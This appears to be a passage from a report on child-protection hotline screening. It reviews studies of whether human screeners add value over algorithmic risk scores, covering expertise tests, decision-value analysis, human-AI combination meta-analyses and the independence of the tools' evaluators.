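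An audit of this kind judges the workers' final choices. Statisticians have also developed tests of whether experts have useful information that a model lacks, even if they use it badly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. They paired patients who matched on all nine facts used in a standard risk score. Then, 1,000 times over, they swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair by coin toss and recounted the errors. If the doctors had known nothing useful beyond the nine facts, their real decisions should have done no better than the shuffled ones.

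The real decisions did much better. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 and removed them in only 2. Yet the doctors were right only 55 percent of the time. They admitted 86 percent of patients, when about 42 percent needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and caught 98 percent of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99 percent. So experts can have information that a score lacks and still do no better than the score.

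A county could pair children who have the same risk score and run the same test on its screeners' decisions, but Alur and colleagues assume that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome. That was roughly true in the hospital, where a specialist usually decided on treatment after the emergency doctor had admitted the patient, but it isn't true at a hotline. If screeners choose the right families and visits prevent the harm, the test may find no expertise. If the outcome is removal, the test may find expertise that the screeners don't have, since a child can hardly be removed without a visit.

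Even real expertise may have no practical value. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that an expert's information helps only when it changes the decision. They define its value as:

value = average of (payoff of the best decision after hearing the expert − payoff of keeping the model's decision)

If an agency considers a missed child four times as bad as a needless visit, and a visit prevents the harm, it should investigate when the risk is above 20 percent. It would not visit a family whose score implies a risk of 15 percent. If the worker's information could move that estimate only to 12 or 18 percent, the estimate would be more accurate, but the agency still would not visit, so the information would be worth nothing. If the information instead moved the estimate to 30 percent for a quarter of such families and to 10 percent for the rest,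 the agency should visit the first group, for a net gain of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 per family. Averaged over all such families, the worker's information would be worth 0.125 per referral, or one-eighth as much as avoiding a needless visit.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a model that reads chest X-rays and 25 combinations of radiologist and condition (five of each). When they weighted both kinds of error equally, the radiologists' information tended to be most useful on the X-rays where it improved the prediction most, in all 25 combinations. When they weighted false alarms five times as heavily as misses, the same information had no estimated effect on the best decision in 18 of the 25.

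This means that workers' extra knowledge does not always justify review. It also suggests concentrating workers' time on families near the threshold, but a hotline should be careful about doing so, because a model built on historical data can't predict which calls will make a low score irrelevant. The method also needs accurate probabilities. In a simulation, a consistent error in the estimated risks led to false findings of benefit in up to half of the cases that had none.

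### What experiments in other fields have found

Most experiments on people working with algorithms can include a group in which the algorithm decides alone, because the decisions are about things like photographs or hotel reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the algorithm did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as screeners do, the shortfall was 0.27.

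The result depended heavily on whether people or the algorithm performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the algorithm was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the algorithm was 73 percent accurate, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the same researchers tested bird photographs, the algorithm was again 73 percent accurate, but people reached 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

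A 2026 update that covers only generative AI has not overturned this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

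*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points when people work with AI. It measures those gains against people working alone, so most of them don't show whether the pair also beat the AI alone. The exception is the result for a weak AI that scored below the typical person. People still improved when they worked with it, so on average the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone.

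These averages are a reason not to assume that human review adds something, but they don't establish whether it does in child protection. The 2026 update excludes simple predictive models, the kind the counties use. It is also unclear whether workers or scores are better at screening. New Zealand's model was more accurate than its staff by a measure that partly favoured the model, and the Allegheny reanalysis was inconclusive about which was better. In the hotel and bird experiments, people judged the same text or picture as the algorithm, while a screener has heard a call that the score may not include. In Colorado, the score covers the family's history and the team covers the allegation, which is closer to the divided tasks that did well in the 2026 update.

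### Who ran the evaluations

The tools' developers helped write the study of racial gaps in Allegheny, and one of them, Rhema Vaithianathan, is also one of the two researchers behind the study of the western county.

Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and a Princeton University centre paid for their trial. But the trial is part of a wider research programme led by Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. The Hillman Foundation funded the 2020 study of Allegheny's faulty scores, and the researchers worked with the county. One of them, Alexandra Chouldechova, also wrote the study of children's injuries treated in hospital with the tool's developers.

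These ties don't make the findings wrong. Developers have the data and know how the tool works, and Grimon and Mills reported several results that weakened when they corrected them. But developers also have reasons to hope for a good result, and an evaluation like this involves many choices, such as which children to leave out and how to combine six kinds of hospital visit. Outside critics can have commitments too, as the American Civil Liberties Union does.

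A county planning a new trial could deal with much of this at little cost. It could name a single measure of harm before the trial starts, leave the list of random assignments with a team that has no connection to the tool, and give a second team the data to repeat the analysis. It should also record the score that workers would have seen for each family in the control group, because those scores are needed to work out what the tool would have decided alone.
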